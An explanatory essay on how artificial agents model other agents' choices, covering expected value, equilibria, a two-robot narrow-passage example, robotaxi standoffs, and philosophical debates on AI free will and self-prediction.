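# How artificial agents should model the choices of other agents

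## The problem of acting without knowing what another agent will do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions that serve some goal. Delivery robots, driverless taxis and programs that trade shares are all agents. Such systems increasingly work among other agents, so the results of their actions depend partly on what those agents do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has dealt with this problem since its beginnings, and AI research took it up later. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the work and defines a model of another agent as a function that takes observations of the interaction so far and returns a prediction of the other agent's next action, its current goal, or the general class of its behaviour (such as "aggressive").

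The problem is hardest when an agent has to act before it sees what another agent does, and cannot inspect that agent's code, goals or reasoning. Here, "the modeller" is the agent that has to decide, and "the other agent" is the system whose choice the modeller must take into account.

### Options, strategies and utilities

An option is an action open to an agent at a point of choice. A strategy is a rule that fixes what the agent does at every point where it may have to choose. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of "grim trigger", in which an agent that meets another repeatedly cooperates until either of them fails to, and never cooperates again after that. Grim trigger is a strategy because it determines whether the agent takes the option of cooperating after every history the two might produce. A strategy may also tell the agent to randomise,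 for instance to cooperate nine times in ten.

A utility is a number representing how good an outcome is according to a particular agent. When an option's outcome is uncertain, the usual measure of the option is its expected value, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A route that leads a robot to the door (utility 10) with probability 0.9 and to a locked gate (utility 0) with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 9. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value.

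When other agents are present, an agent's best option usually depends on what they do. A best response is the option that does best for an agent given what it believes the others will do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number, or 2 each if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the best response to a 6 is a 5, and so on down to 0. In the only equilibrium, both agents pick 0, the service is worthless, and each gets a utility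 of 2. This happens even though the agents wanted almost exactly what the people who commissioned the service wanted, which was quality. Giving each agent nearly the right goals therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, which also depends on what each agent expects of the other.

### Three kinds of branching point

A decision tree is a drawing of a decision situation. It starts at one point, forks wherever things could go more than one way, and ends in a set of outcomes. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) uses trees with three kinds of fork.

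An event with several possible branches can be a choice, a chance event or an ambiguous event. A choice belongs to a particular agent. In a chance event, each branch has a probability. For example, a robot's maker may have records showing that its wheels slip on wet paving in 2 runs out of 100. In an ambiguous event, the agents know which branches are possible but have no good grounds for assigning probabilities to them. Whether a gate installed last night is locked could be an event of this kind. Uncertainty with probabilities is called risk, and uncertainty without them is called ambiguity.

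A game tree puts choices in order, so to represent simultaneous choices, the modeler draws one agent's choice first and marks the second agent's forks as indistinguishable to that agent. The second agent knows it is at one of these forks and has the same options at each, but can't tell which one it has reached.

The notation does not settle how the modeller should treat another agent's choice, which from the modeller's side is an event. The modeller could assign it probabilities, as with the slipping wheels, or treat it as ambiguous, as with the new gate. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) does the latter, grouping the choices of all outside agents with the ambiguous events. But its purpose is moral. It aims to determine who is responsible for a bad outcome without letting an agent excuse itself by pointing to what it expected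 others to do. A robot that only has to get through a gap may have less reason to give up on probabilities. Ambiguity about what another agent will choose is called strategic ambiguity, and researchers dispute whether the modeller really faces it or only ordinary risk.

### The passage example

Two delivery robots from different makers arrive at opposite ends of a passage that is wide enough for one. Each must choose whether to enter or wait, and they choose at the same time without communicating. If one robot, the modeller, waits, it gets a utility of 2 whatever the other does. If it enters and the other waits, it gets 10. If both enter, they meet in the middle and the modeller gets −10. The other robot's utilities follow the same rules. In each cell below, the modeller's utility comes first.

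| | Other robot yields | Other robot enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Modeller waits** | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| **Modeller enters** | 10, 2 | −10, −10 |

Each robot does best to enter if the other waits and to wait if the other enters. If neither robot randomises, there are two equilibria, one in which the modeller goes first and one in which the other robot does. Because the payoffs are symmetric, the robots cannot determine from the table which one to play.

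Now let q be the probability that the other robot yields. Entering brings 10 with probability q and −10 with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

Entering is worth 20q − 10, where q is the probability that the other robot yields, and waiting is worth 2. The modeller should therefore enter only if q exceeds 0.6. If the other robot is as likely to yield as to enter, entering is worth 0 and the modeller should wait. If the other robot yields nine times in ten, entering is worth 8.

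The threshold depends on the stakes. If waiting is worth w, a clear run g and a clash −c, entering is the better choice when q exceeds (w + c)/(g + c). If the clash is ten times as bad, at −100, q must be above about 0.93 before the modeller should enter. The modeller doesn't need the exact value of q, only which side of the threshold it lies on. With the clash at its original −10, knowing that q is between 0.7 and 0.9 is enough to justify entering, but knowing just that it is above 0.5 is not enough to decide.

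Suppose the modeller could see the other robot's move before making its own, and the other robot still yielded with probability q. The modeller would enter if the other robot yielded and wait otherwise, for an expected value of 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. At q = 0.6 that is 6.8, which is 4.8 more than the best it can expect without seeing the move.

On the standard analysis, an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma can find its best response without knowing anything about its opponent. Each of two agents either cooperates or defects. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and cooperating is worth 3q, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever q is. At the passage, however, the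 best response depends on q, so the analysis depends on what the modeller may assume about q.

### Machines from different makers

Something close to the passage example happened in Austin, Texas, in October 2026, when driverless taxis from three companies got in each other's way on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. 610 KONA's *Video Captures 3 Cybertaxis in Texas Behaving Like Human Drivers* dates the event to 25 October, during a Formula 1 weekend that had brought out extra taxis. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") gives the fullest description, based on a bystander's video. A Tesla Cybercab sat behind a parked car. A Waymo heading the same way was in the middle of the road, and a Zoox, from Amazon's robotaxi company, came towards it. The Zoox gradually backed up until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo kept closing in, although by then it had space to pass.

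The evidence is thin because the video ends before showing how the cars got out, and the accounts include no explanation from the companies. The accounts also disagree about which car reversed. In ifeng's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a repost on a self-publishing platform, it was the Cybercab rather than the Zoox. Some viewers guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and treated it as a car ahead that would soon drive on. If so, the root cause was a perception error, which no theory of other agents' choices would fix.

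Even so, the incident shows why q is hard to estimate. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) points out that the companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. A value of q that fits human drivers may be badly wrong for a Zoox. The companies also had little time to learn a better one. According to ifeng, Zoox put its cars on Austin's streets in March 2026 and Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public on 4 September, about seven weeks before the standoff. Human drivers settle such situations with a glance or a wave, but the three fleets, by the same account, have no way to negotiate with one another.

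The makers could agree on a rule, for instance that the northbound machine goes first. This would solve the passage example, since it picks one of the two equilibria and both robots would know which. Albrecht and Stone likewise call modelling especially important where agents lack shared protocols for communication and coordination. But the rule has to assign the two machines different actions. VSE42's *Роботы-курьеры устроили дорожный беспредел в Балашихе* describes two delivery robots, apparently both run by the Russian company Yandex, that ended up bumper to bumper on a narrow pavement outside Moscow. Their program requires robots in this position to back off in turn. Both tried to give way at once, there was no room to manoeuvre, and they froze. Remote operators stand by to take over in such cases.

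Interactions between artificial agents can do more harm than leaving two robots jammed. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. They expect such encounters to become more common and more damaging as AI systems control more of the world, and they warn that the damage could be physical in vehicles, the electrical grid and military systems.

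### Part of nature, or an agent

An agent could treat other agents as it treats the weather. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Number of Agents*, calls this single-agent reasoning, in which the agent assumes that everything else, including other agents, is part of nature and has no purposes. In multiagent reasoning, the agent takes the other agents' reasoning into account. According to the textbook, treating other agents as part of nature is reasonable if they won't change what they do because of what the agent does.

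At the passage, this condition is easy to break. Suppose robots coming the other way yielded in 70 of the modeller's 100 recorded meetings. If the modeller treats these records like rainfall records, it sets q = 0.7. Entering is then worth 4, twice as much as waiting, so the modeller enters. But the other maker may have similar records and may have programmed its robot to do the same calculation, in which case both robots enter and each gets −10. The figure of 0.7 was correct for past meetings but stopped being correct once both sides acted on it, whereas rainfall doesn't change because people carry umbrellas. Another agent may also deliberately exploit the modeller, for example by pushing ahead once it learns that the modeller always waits for pushy robots. This is why, as the textbook notes, an agent among other agents often does best to act partly at random.

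Treating the other robot as an agent means reasoning about a reasoner, which is much harder than reasoning about rain, especially when both robots act at once. Even a fairly simple version of the task is hard. Albrecht and Stone report that if the modeller assumes the other agent is a finite automaton, a machine that steps between a limited number of internal states, then learning which automaton it is from its behaviour is NP-complete, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Because of this difficulty, a robot crossing a busy square is probably right to treat most of the crowd as moving obstacles.

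The modeller can handle q, its probability for what the robot at the far end of the passage will do, in several ways. It may decline to assign q a value, reasoning that the other robot's choice is free, and choose by a rule for ambiguity, such as guarding against the worst case. It may assume that the other robot is rational and predict its choice from its payoffs. It may estimate q from what that robot, or robots like it, did before. Or it may hold that the other robot's choice is linked to its own, as it might be if both ran the same software, in which case it needs the value of q given that it enters.

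## What makes another agent's choice free

One reason for refusing to assign q a value is that the other robot's choice is free. People mean at least four things by this, and a robot can be free in one sense but not another.

A choice may be free because the agent has several options, as when the other robot could either enter or wait. It may also be free because the agent's own goals determine which option it takes. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this second sense to software that changes its own architecture, and counts such a change as free if it fits the agent's values and doesn't violate the core of its personality. In a third sense, a choice is free if nobody interferes with it. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, defines free will as an agent's ability to select among alternatives it has put together itself, without interference from other agents. A remotely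 controlled delivery robot is not free in this sense, even though it is physically able to go either way.

Finally, "free" can mean unpredictable. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) quotes a strict version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a system is free only if outsiders' knowledge doesn't determine even the probabilities of what it will do. A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to enter or wait isn't free by this standard, because outsiders know that q is 0.5. Of the four senses, only Aaronson's directly supports leaving q blank, because it leaves the modeller with ambiguity and not just risk. A robot could be free in the other three senses, following its own goals with both options open and no interference, and still yield nine times in ten. Whether the modeller may put a probability on such a choice is a separate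 dispute.

### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: the system has different courses of action it could take.
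3. Causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions are what makes the difference to its actions.

A belief can be any internal state that represents how things are, and a desire can be any internal state that represents a target or ranks outcomes. Software can therefore have both.

According to List, a system has causal control over an action when the action varies with what the system believes and wants, and not with the fine details of its physical state. Suppose the other robot enters the passage because it believes the passage is empty. The belief makes the difference if the robot would not have entered without it, and would still have entered with it in similar circumstances, such as with a slightly fuller battery. The exact pattern of charges in the robot's chips usually doesn't make the difference, because the robot would still have entered if the pattern had been slightly different.

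These conditions are deliberately modest. An agent doesn't have to break the laws of nature or have shaped its own character, and a judge requires neither when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. The agent doesn't have to be conscious either. Moral responsibility requires more than free will in this sense, because it also takes a capacity for moral thought. Free will belongs to the running system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it, and can come in degrees. A chatbot that acts only when prompted may have free will while it is choosing and be dormant the rest of the time, which List compares to an animal in hibernation.

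### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

The second condition seems hard for software to meet. If an algorithm is deterministic, its exact state at one moment determines what it does next, so it never has more than one possible next action.

In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism. Some of them drop the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise, pointing to Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" and still seems to have acted freely. Others keep the requirement and deny that the past or the laws of nature are fixed, which many philosophers find too much to accept, according to *No Easy Compatibilism*. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) keeps the requirement but changes the description used to judge what is possible.

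In the argument's model, a system is in one state at each moment, and a history is a sequence of states. The system is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree at every later moment. Let a function σ map each exact state to a coarse state, which several exact states can share. Applying σ at every moment turns each exact history into a coarse history. An action is possible for the agent at a given moment if the agent takes it in some coarse history that matches the actual coarse history up to that moment.

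Suppose the other robot at the passage runs a program with four internal states. In states 1 and 2, the robot stands at the entrance, and the states differ only in whether a hidden counter is even or odd. State 1 always leads to state 3, where the robot waits, and state 2 always leads to state 4, where it enters.

| Exact state now | Coarse state now | Exact state next | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|---|
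| 1 | At the entrance | 3 | Waiting |
| 2 | At the entrance | 4 | In the passage |

In the exact histories, state 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4. But σ maps states 1 and 2 to the same coarse state, so the two coarse histories start the same and then diverge. The robot can therefore do either thing given its coarse state, even though its exact state allows only one and nothing in the program is random. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is deterministic without specifying the level of description.

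This program still doesn't have free will under the three conditions. A counter determines what it does, not a goal, so it lacks causal control. We can also explain its behaviour completely from the table, without mentioning choice. List says much the same of thermostats and chess computers. A rule that takes each position to the next describes a chess computer just as well as saying that it chooses the move it rates highest, so there is no need to credit it with free will.

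The model implies that better programs can lack alternatives. List's coarse description is the one our best theory of agents would use, which mentions an agent's beliefs, goals and surroundings, rather than whatever an outsider happens to see. So two exact states count as the same only if the robot believes and wants the same things in both. But a robot that reliably takes the option with the highest expected value will then do the same thing in both, unless its options tie, as they do at q = 0.6, where entering and waiting are each worth 2. Without a tie, its coarse histories don't fork, so it has no alternatives. List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would undermine free will, but he doubts that it holds for people. His reasons are that genes, upbringing and the like only shift the probabilities of what people do, and that people sometimes act against their own preferences,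 which good software might never do.

When coarse histories do fork, the opposite worry arises. If an agent's beliefs and goals are compatible with either action, the one it takes looks like a fluke. List answers that an action can be possible for an agent without being rational for it. Luther could have taken back his criticism of the Church, but only by betraying what he believed. This works for Luther because a human being can betray his beliefs. A program that can't act against its goals needs a different argument to show that it has alternatives, and List looks for one in the way we explain choices.

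### Does decision theory presuppose free will?

Decision theory describes an agent as facing a menu of options and picking one. List argues that this description makes sense only if the agent could really take any of them, and builds on it an argument for free will in people:

1. We can explain or predict human behaviour reasonably well.
2. We can do so only if we treat people as agents who make choices.
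3. Treating people as agents who make choices relies on the postulate that they have free will.
4. If we can't explain something well without a postulate, we have provisional reason to believe the postulate.

It follows that we have provisional reason to believe that people have free will.

Few people would dispute the first premise. In *Free Will and Determinism*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa (2013) points out that a $100 bill won't lie on a pavement for five days, whether or not the passers-by have free will. List supports the second premise by contrasting planets with people. An astronomer explains the motion of Mars with a rule that derives its next state from its present one, and Mars has no options. Nobody can explain in this way why people vote for populist parties or keep appointments. The premise is about people, though, and carries over only to machines that we can't explain well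 in any other way.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose an economist records that someone takes the apple when an apple, a banana and a coconut are available, and the banana when only the banana and the coconut are. If the person never has alternatives, the economist would have to rewrite the second record to state that only the banana is possible when the person falsely believes she can take either fruit. That would require knowing her false beliefs, but economists rely on choices because they can observe them without knowing what anyone believes. Advice would also suffer, since there is no point in telling a robot that it ought to wait if it can't.

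An option on an agent's menu could instead be anything the agent would carry out if it decided to. The other robot's menu would then contain the commands that its motors obey, which engineers can check and which don't require an open future. List rejects this reading because it implies that someone whose obsession prevents them from even trying to act differently is still able to do so. That is a good objection when deciding whether to blame the person, but an engineer listing what a robot can do at a passage needs only this reading. The third premise therefore looks doubtful, at least for machines. List's defence of the premise also covers only agency and alternatives, leaving causal control to other work.

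The fourth premise rests on a comparison with physics. Physicists believe in gravity, which nobody can see, because their best explanations need it. List thinks it would be cherry-picking to accept gravity on these grounds while treating choice as a useful fiction. A person who regards all unobservable things in science as useful fictions can consistently say the same of gravity and choice.

In a 2007 paper that List quotes at length, Gilboa calls free will an illusion, but one that rational choice can't do without. He argues that a rational agent has to do two things that conflict. It has to compare what would happen under each of its options, which means regarding each as possible. It also has to learn from evidence, including evidence about itself, so it often knows what it will do. Gilboa knows, for example, that he will take coffee over tea and won't jump out of the window. He concludes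 that "we often need to consider as possible worlds that we know are impossible."

The modeller at the passage is in this position. If q is 0.4, entering is worth −2 and waiting is worth 2. A modeller that knows it always takes the better option can conclude that it will wait, but only after considering entering.

List replies that knowing one won't do something is different from knowing that one can't. Gilboa could jump, though it would be irrational. This reply seems right about him, and it removes the contradiction as he states it. It is less convincing for the modeller. If the modeller's program has no way of taking the worse option, there is no difference between "won't" and "can't", and entering was only ever a term in a calculation, so Gilboa's account describes a reliable optimiser more accurately than it describes him.

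### Real openness or an observer's ignorance

Perhaps a coarse description creates alternatives only by omitting the facts that rule them out. Only someone who can't see the hidden counter will say that the robot could go either way. *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* (Galeazzi and Rendsvig, 2022) argues that on this reading the freedom in List's model is an "epistemic illusion", since there is only one alternative whether or not anyone knows which.

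They also consider a more substantial reading, on which the agent can really bring about either branch, and conclude that it fails too, for a different reason. Suppose the robot is in state 1. To enter, it would have to make state 4 follow state 1, which the program rules out, or switch to state 2, which has a different past. No one would ascribe either ability to a robot or a person.

List's reply, which Galeazzi and Rendsvig quote from a 2019 article, defines a system as indeterministic at the coarse level if its coarse state doesn't determine its next coarse state. The definition doesn't mention exact states, so it is no objection that they determine everything. Galeazzi and Rendsvig agree that the model satisfies the definition. But at any moment the robot is in just one exact state, which determines the coarse one. Only one coarse history can therefore come about, and the other branches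 are possible only under the definition. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model built on assumptions to which List's approach is committed. In that model, determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

List's second reply is that beliefs and desires also appear only in coarse descriptions of people, not in physics, yet few of us conclude that they are unreal. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) makes the related point that regularities in what agents believe and intend may be "real patterns", not just products of our ignorance of the physical details. This is a fair answer to the charge of ignorance. An engineer who knew every exact state of a complicated robot might still group the states by what the robot believes, because that grouping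 explains the robot's behavior.

But the same engineer would also know which branch the robot was about to take. The critics seem to be right that the robot doesn't gain the power to take the other branch just because the pattern is real. Galeazzi and Rendsvig hold that nobody can settle whether free will and determinism are incompatible until someone works out in detail how physical states relate to the states of agents. The table does this for the four-state program, but nobody has anything close to such a table for people.

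### A drinker, a secret program and a stronger rival

A predictable choice can still be free. List, for example, doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him well can predict that he will order something else in a bar. He could order either kind of drink, his own preferences decide which, and nobody interferes, so he is free in every sense except that of being unpredictable. His friends predict his order from what he wants, whereas an astronomer predicts an eclipse from the laws of motion. List calls the first kind of prediction "rational" and the second "nomological", and argues that a rational prediction presupposes that the person has a choice. Being unpredictable isn't sufficient for free will either, since solar flares are unpredictable and have no free will.

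The example also shows that two of the senses are in tension. The more firmly an agent's goals determine what it does, the more easily anyone who knows those goals can predict it. Suppose the other robot always yields because it ranks a blocked passage below every other outcome. Its choice is as much its own as List's is in the bar, but a modeller that knows how it chooses can enter and collect its 10.

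Suppose only the owner of the four-state program can read its code and counter. The owner knows that the robot is in state 1 and will wait, while the modeller sees only a robot at an entrance. If freedom means being unpredictable, the robot is free with respect to the modeller and, at the same moment, unfree with respect to its owner. The other senses of freedom don't depend on the observer in this way. Reading the counter doesn't by itself interfere with the robot, though it would make interference easier.

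Burgess treats this as the normal condition of agents, which can't see inside one another. Even a deterministic agent will look non-deterministic to the others, because an observer has to sample a signal twice as fast as it can change to follow it perfectly, and agents that watch one another can't all be twice as fast as the others. On this view, a choice looks free as long as we don't see the process behind it, and Burgess suspects that our own experience of free will is an illusion of this kind. The sampling argument has limits, since a robot approaching a passage moves slowly enough for most sensors to follow. The bigger obstacle at the passage is the hidden counter, which faster sampling wouldn't reveal.

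If unpredictability depends on the observer, freedom could be defined the same way, so that an agent is free relative to a particular rival to the extent that the rival can't work out what it will do. This would explain why people who don't mind their choices having causes do mind others knowing those causes. It would also make freedom depend on relative ability, so an agent might be free among its equals but lose its freedom when a far more capable rival arrived, even though the agent itself hadn't changed.

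Being predictable can be a serious disadvantage. Suppose the modeller must leave a building by one of two doors, and a rival locks one of them. The modeller gets 10 if its door is open and 0 if it isn't. If it picks at random and the rival can't foresee the pick, it gets 5 on average. If the rival can foresee the pick, the modeller gets 0 every time, and what it wants has no effect on the outcome. Randomising helps only if the rival can't predict the random numbers, and most programs generate theirs by a deterministic rule.

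At the passage, however, being predictable can help. Suppose the rival foresees what the modeller will do and picks its own best response. If the modeller is going to wait, the rival enters and the modeller gets 2. If the modeller is going to enter, the rival waits, taking 2 instead of −10, and the modeller gets 10. So the modeller should enter if this rival can predict it perfectly, and it does better than it could expect against a robot whose choice it had to guess. The modeller's goals still shape the outcome even though the rival can predict its choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has lost its freedom.

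A capable rival is more dangerous when it uses its predictions to steer the modeller's choices. *Against Coercion* notes that anyone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary causation, and that digital agents need a similar distinction. Suppose the rival feeds the modeller a false record in which robots at this passage yielded only 30 times in 100. The modeller sets q at 0.3, calculates that entering is worth −4, and waits. The modeller had both options and followed its own goals, but the rival decided what it would do.

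## Whether a free choice can be given a probability

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent can't coherently decide what to do and predict what it will do at the same time. Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, sums up a similar view, which he has held since 1976, as "no probabilities for acts". If they are right, and the reason is that choices are free, the modeller may have to leave q blank too, since the other robot's choice could be just as free.

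### Predicting one's own choice

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, an agent that is making a choice isn't certain that it will take any particular option, or certain that it won't. Under the strong thesis, it assigns no probabilities to its options at all, so it can't consider itself 70% likely to take one of them. Levi and Spohn defend the strong thesis, but only for the choice the agent is making now. They don't object to it predicting what it will choose next week.

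Spohn's main argument is that such probabilities play no role in the decision. Suppose that q is 0.9, so that entering is worth 8 and waiting is worth 2. The modeller should enter, even if it initially thought it would probably wait, because its probability of waiting is not used in the calculation. Once it has decided, it can predict that it will enter, but the prediction adds nothing to the decision.

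Levi argues from bets. On a common definition, an agent's probability for an event is its betting rate: the price at which it would as willingly buy a bet on the event as sell one, divided by the prize. If its fair price is 90 for a bet that pays 200 when it rains, its probability of rain is 0.45. Now suppose someone offers the modeller a bet that pays 1 if the modeller itself enters, at a price P. With q at 0.9, its four possible plans have these values:

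| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Enters** | 9 − P | 8 |
| **Waits** | 2 − P | 2 |

At any price below 1, the best plan is to enter and take the bet, so the modeller's betting rate for entering is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the modeller is already certain that it will enter. Under Levi's version of the weak thesis, an option has to be something the agent hasn't ruled out, so waiting is no longer an option. A rule to take the best option then excludes nothing. Levi thinks principles of choice must sometimes exclude something, and concludes that the modeller shouldn't assign these probabilities.

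Rabinowicz reconstructs an earlier argument of Spohn's about bets on the worse option, which here is waiting. Waiting with a bet is better than entering without one only if the net gain, the prize minus the price, is more than 6. The modeller would therefore pay 3 for a bet that pays 10 if it waits, because it would end up with 9. It would not pay 0.5 for a bet that pays 5 if it waits, even though the odds are better, because it would end up with only 6.5. No single probability of waiting is consistent with both decisions.

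Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to bet that it will enter and then enter, as a package, but unwilling to buy the bet alone. A modeller with any doubt that it will enter after paying shouldn't pay nearly the full prize for the bet. Levi answers that the package is one of the modeller's options, and that an agent choosing among options must assume it can carry out whichever one it picks. If the modeller can only bet on what it will do, without controlling it, it is predicting rather than deliberating, and Levi doesn't object to probabilities in that case.

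Rabinowicz also questions the definition. A bet on one's own action changes the reasons for the action, so it is a poor measure of how likely the action was before. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it, because he would lie awake worrying. Levi concedes that his argument assumes that probabilities are betting rates. He says that an agent could have probabilities for its options in some other sense, but that they would be useless to it in deliberation. This concession leaves the betting argument with little force of its own, so the case for the strong thesis depends on Spohn's point that the probabilities are useless in deliberation.

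Probabilities for an agent's own choices may be useful while it is still deliberating. Hájek notes that an agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. A modeller that hasn't finished calculating 20q − 10 is in this position and could reasonably give each option a probability in the meantime. Similarly, someone still deliberating between two job offers may become more likely to take one of them when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, deliberation largely consists of adjusting such probabilities until one option's probability is close to 1.

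The weak thesis also has critics. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes a person whose best friend is confident that the person will adopt a child. The person trusts the friend and so shares this confidence, but doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend does and still has to decide. Hieronymi sees no conflict here, because an outcome can depend on a decision even when everyone is sure how the decision will go. Conversely, someone with a 30% risk of a genetic illness that no decision can change faces an uncertain outcome but has nothing to decide about it.

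Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the dispute is about words. They imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that continually estimates what its owner will do. The owner has probabilities for the choice at hand if we count the assistant's estimates as the owner's, but may have none otherwise. A delivery robot can be built this way, with one module that picks its actions and another that forecasts them, for example to tell a customer when to expect a parcel. For such a robot, the strong thesis amounts to advice not to feed the forecast back into the module that chooses. That advice is usually good, and it doesn't limit what the robot may predict about other agents.

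### Unknown or undecided

*Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty about one's own choices from uncertainty about other agents' choices. For example, a teacher and a student may both be uncertain which grade the student will get. The teacher hasn't decided yet and can end the uncertainty by deciding, but the student doesn't know the grade and can only gather evidence or wait. An outsider can't control what an agent decides, so Hansson concludes that the outsider's uncertainty about it is always a lack of knowledge.

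At the passage, the modeller has yet to decide whether to enter, and it doesn't know whether the other robot will yield. Neither argument for the strong thesis applies to q, the probability that the other robot yields. This probability does affect the value of entering, and a bet on the other robot's choice works like a bet on rain. If q is 0.9, the modeller should pay up to 0.9 for a bet that pays 1 if the other robot yields, because it can't guarantee a win by making that choice itself. Spohn accepts this asymmetry. He holds that an agent's present actions have no causes from its own point of view, but that an observer may regard the same actions as caused and perhaps even determined.

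The logician Haim Gaifman also separates an agent's own choices from other people's, but for a different reason. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) gives an example in which Clive asks Eve for a loan. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, warns Eve that Clive probably won't repay it, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages her own estimates with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8. On Gaifman's figures, lending is then worth −0.86 to Eve and refusing is worth 0, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's second prediction wrong and lower her weight to, say, 0.7. Lending would then be worth 0.36, so Eve should lend, which would make the prediction right and raise the weight again. Gaifman avoids this circle by barring an agent from using forecasts of the choice it is making as reasons for that choice.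 The agent may still reason about other people's choices, which don't create the circle.

Much of game theory can therefore be kept even if agents cannot predict their own choices. Game theorists often assume common knowledge of rationality: every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. This implies that each player knows it will act rationally itself, which can conflict with the weak thesis. Rabinowicz suggests that for games in which everyone moves once, it is enough if each player believes that all the *others* are rational, believes that they believe the same about everyone but themselves, and so on. He is less sure how to keep results that require the players to share probabilities for every combination of actions, since those combinations include each player's own actions.

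People sometimes feel that predicting a free agent treats it as a mere object. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova compares two people who want to run a marathon. One has kept only 30% of past resolutions to exercise. The other is disciplined but needs to win a place by lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat the 30% like a lottery result, since sticking to the training is up to that runner. Vavova accepts that the bookmaker disregards the runner's agency, but finds this unproblematic because the bookmaker is asking what will happen, not what to do. The modeller is in the bookmaker's position when it asks whether the other robot will yield.

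The ban does extend to another agent's choice when the two choices are linked. Hájek imagines having a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does. If he may not assign a probability to his own choice, he may not assign one to his twin's, because the two probabilities would be equal. A modeller that expects a robot with the same software to make the same choice would face the same restriction on q. Hájek counts this against the strong thesis, though its defenders could accept this consequence.

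A prediction can also fail because the other agent learns of it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebel called Bob who does the opposite of whatever prediction he sees. It concludes that no prediction shown to Bob can be right if he always manages to rebel, even if the machine knows everything about him. But this limit applies only to announced predictions. If the robot at the other end of the passage behaves like Bob, the modeller could announce that the robot will probably enter, privately expect it to yield, and go ahead.

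### From freedom to the lack of a justified probability

That q is unknown doesn't mean that the modeller has good grounds for any particular value. The lock on the gate installed last night is unknown too, and the agents have no probability for it. Heitzig and Hiller argue that other agents' choices are always like this where responsibility is concerned. In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, they state three claims: that every agent has free will, that beliefs about what others will do therefore can't be "reasonable" beliefs that justify one's conduct, and that an ideal judge should disregard such beliefs in assessing responsibility. They say that they interpret free will as implying the second claim, but they don't spell out why it should. The argument needs further premises, and needs one more before it tells the modeller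 what to do:

1. Every agent has free will. (Stated)
2. If a choice is free, nothing that others can observe beforehand indicates how likely each option is. (Supplied)
3. A belief about how likely something is can justify conduct only if it rests on such an indication. (Supplied)
4. So beliefs about how likely others are to act in some way can't justify conduct. (Stated)
5. A judge of responsibility should therefore disregard them. (Stated)
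6. An agent should base its decisions only on beliefs that could justify its conduct to such a judge. (Supplied)
7. So the modeller should not use a value of q. (Supplied)

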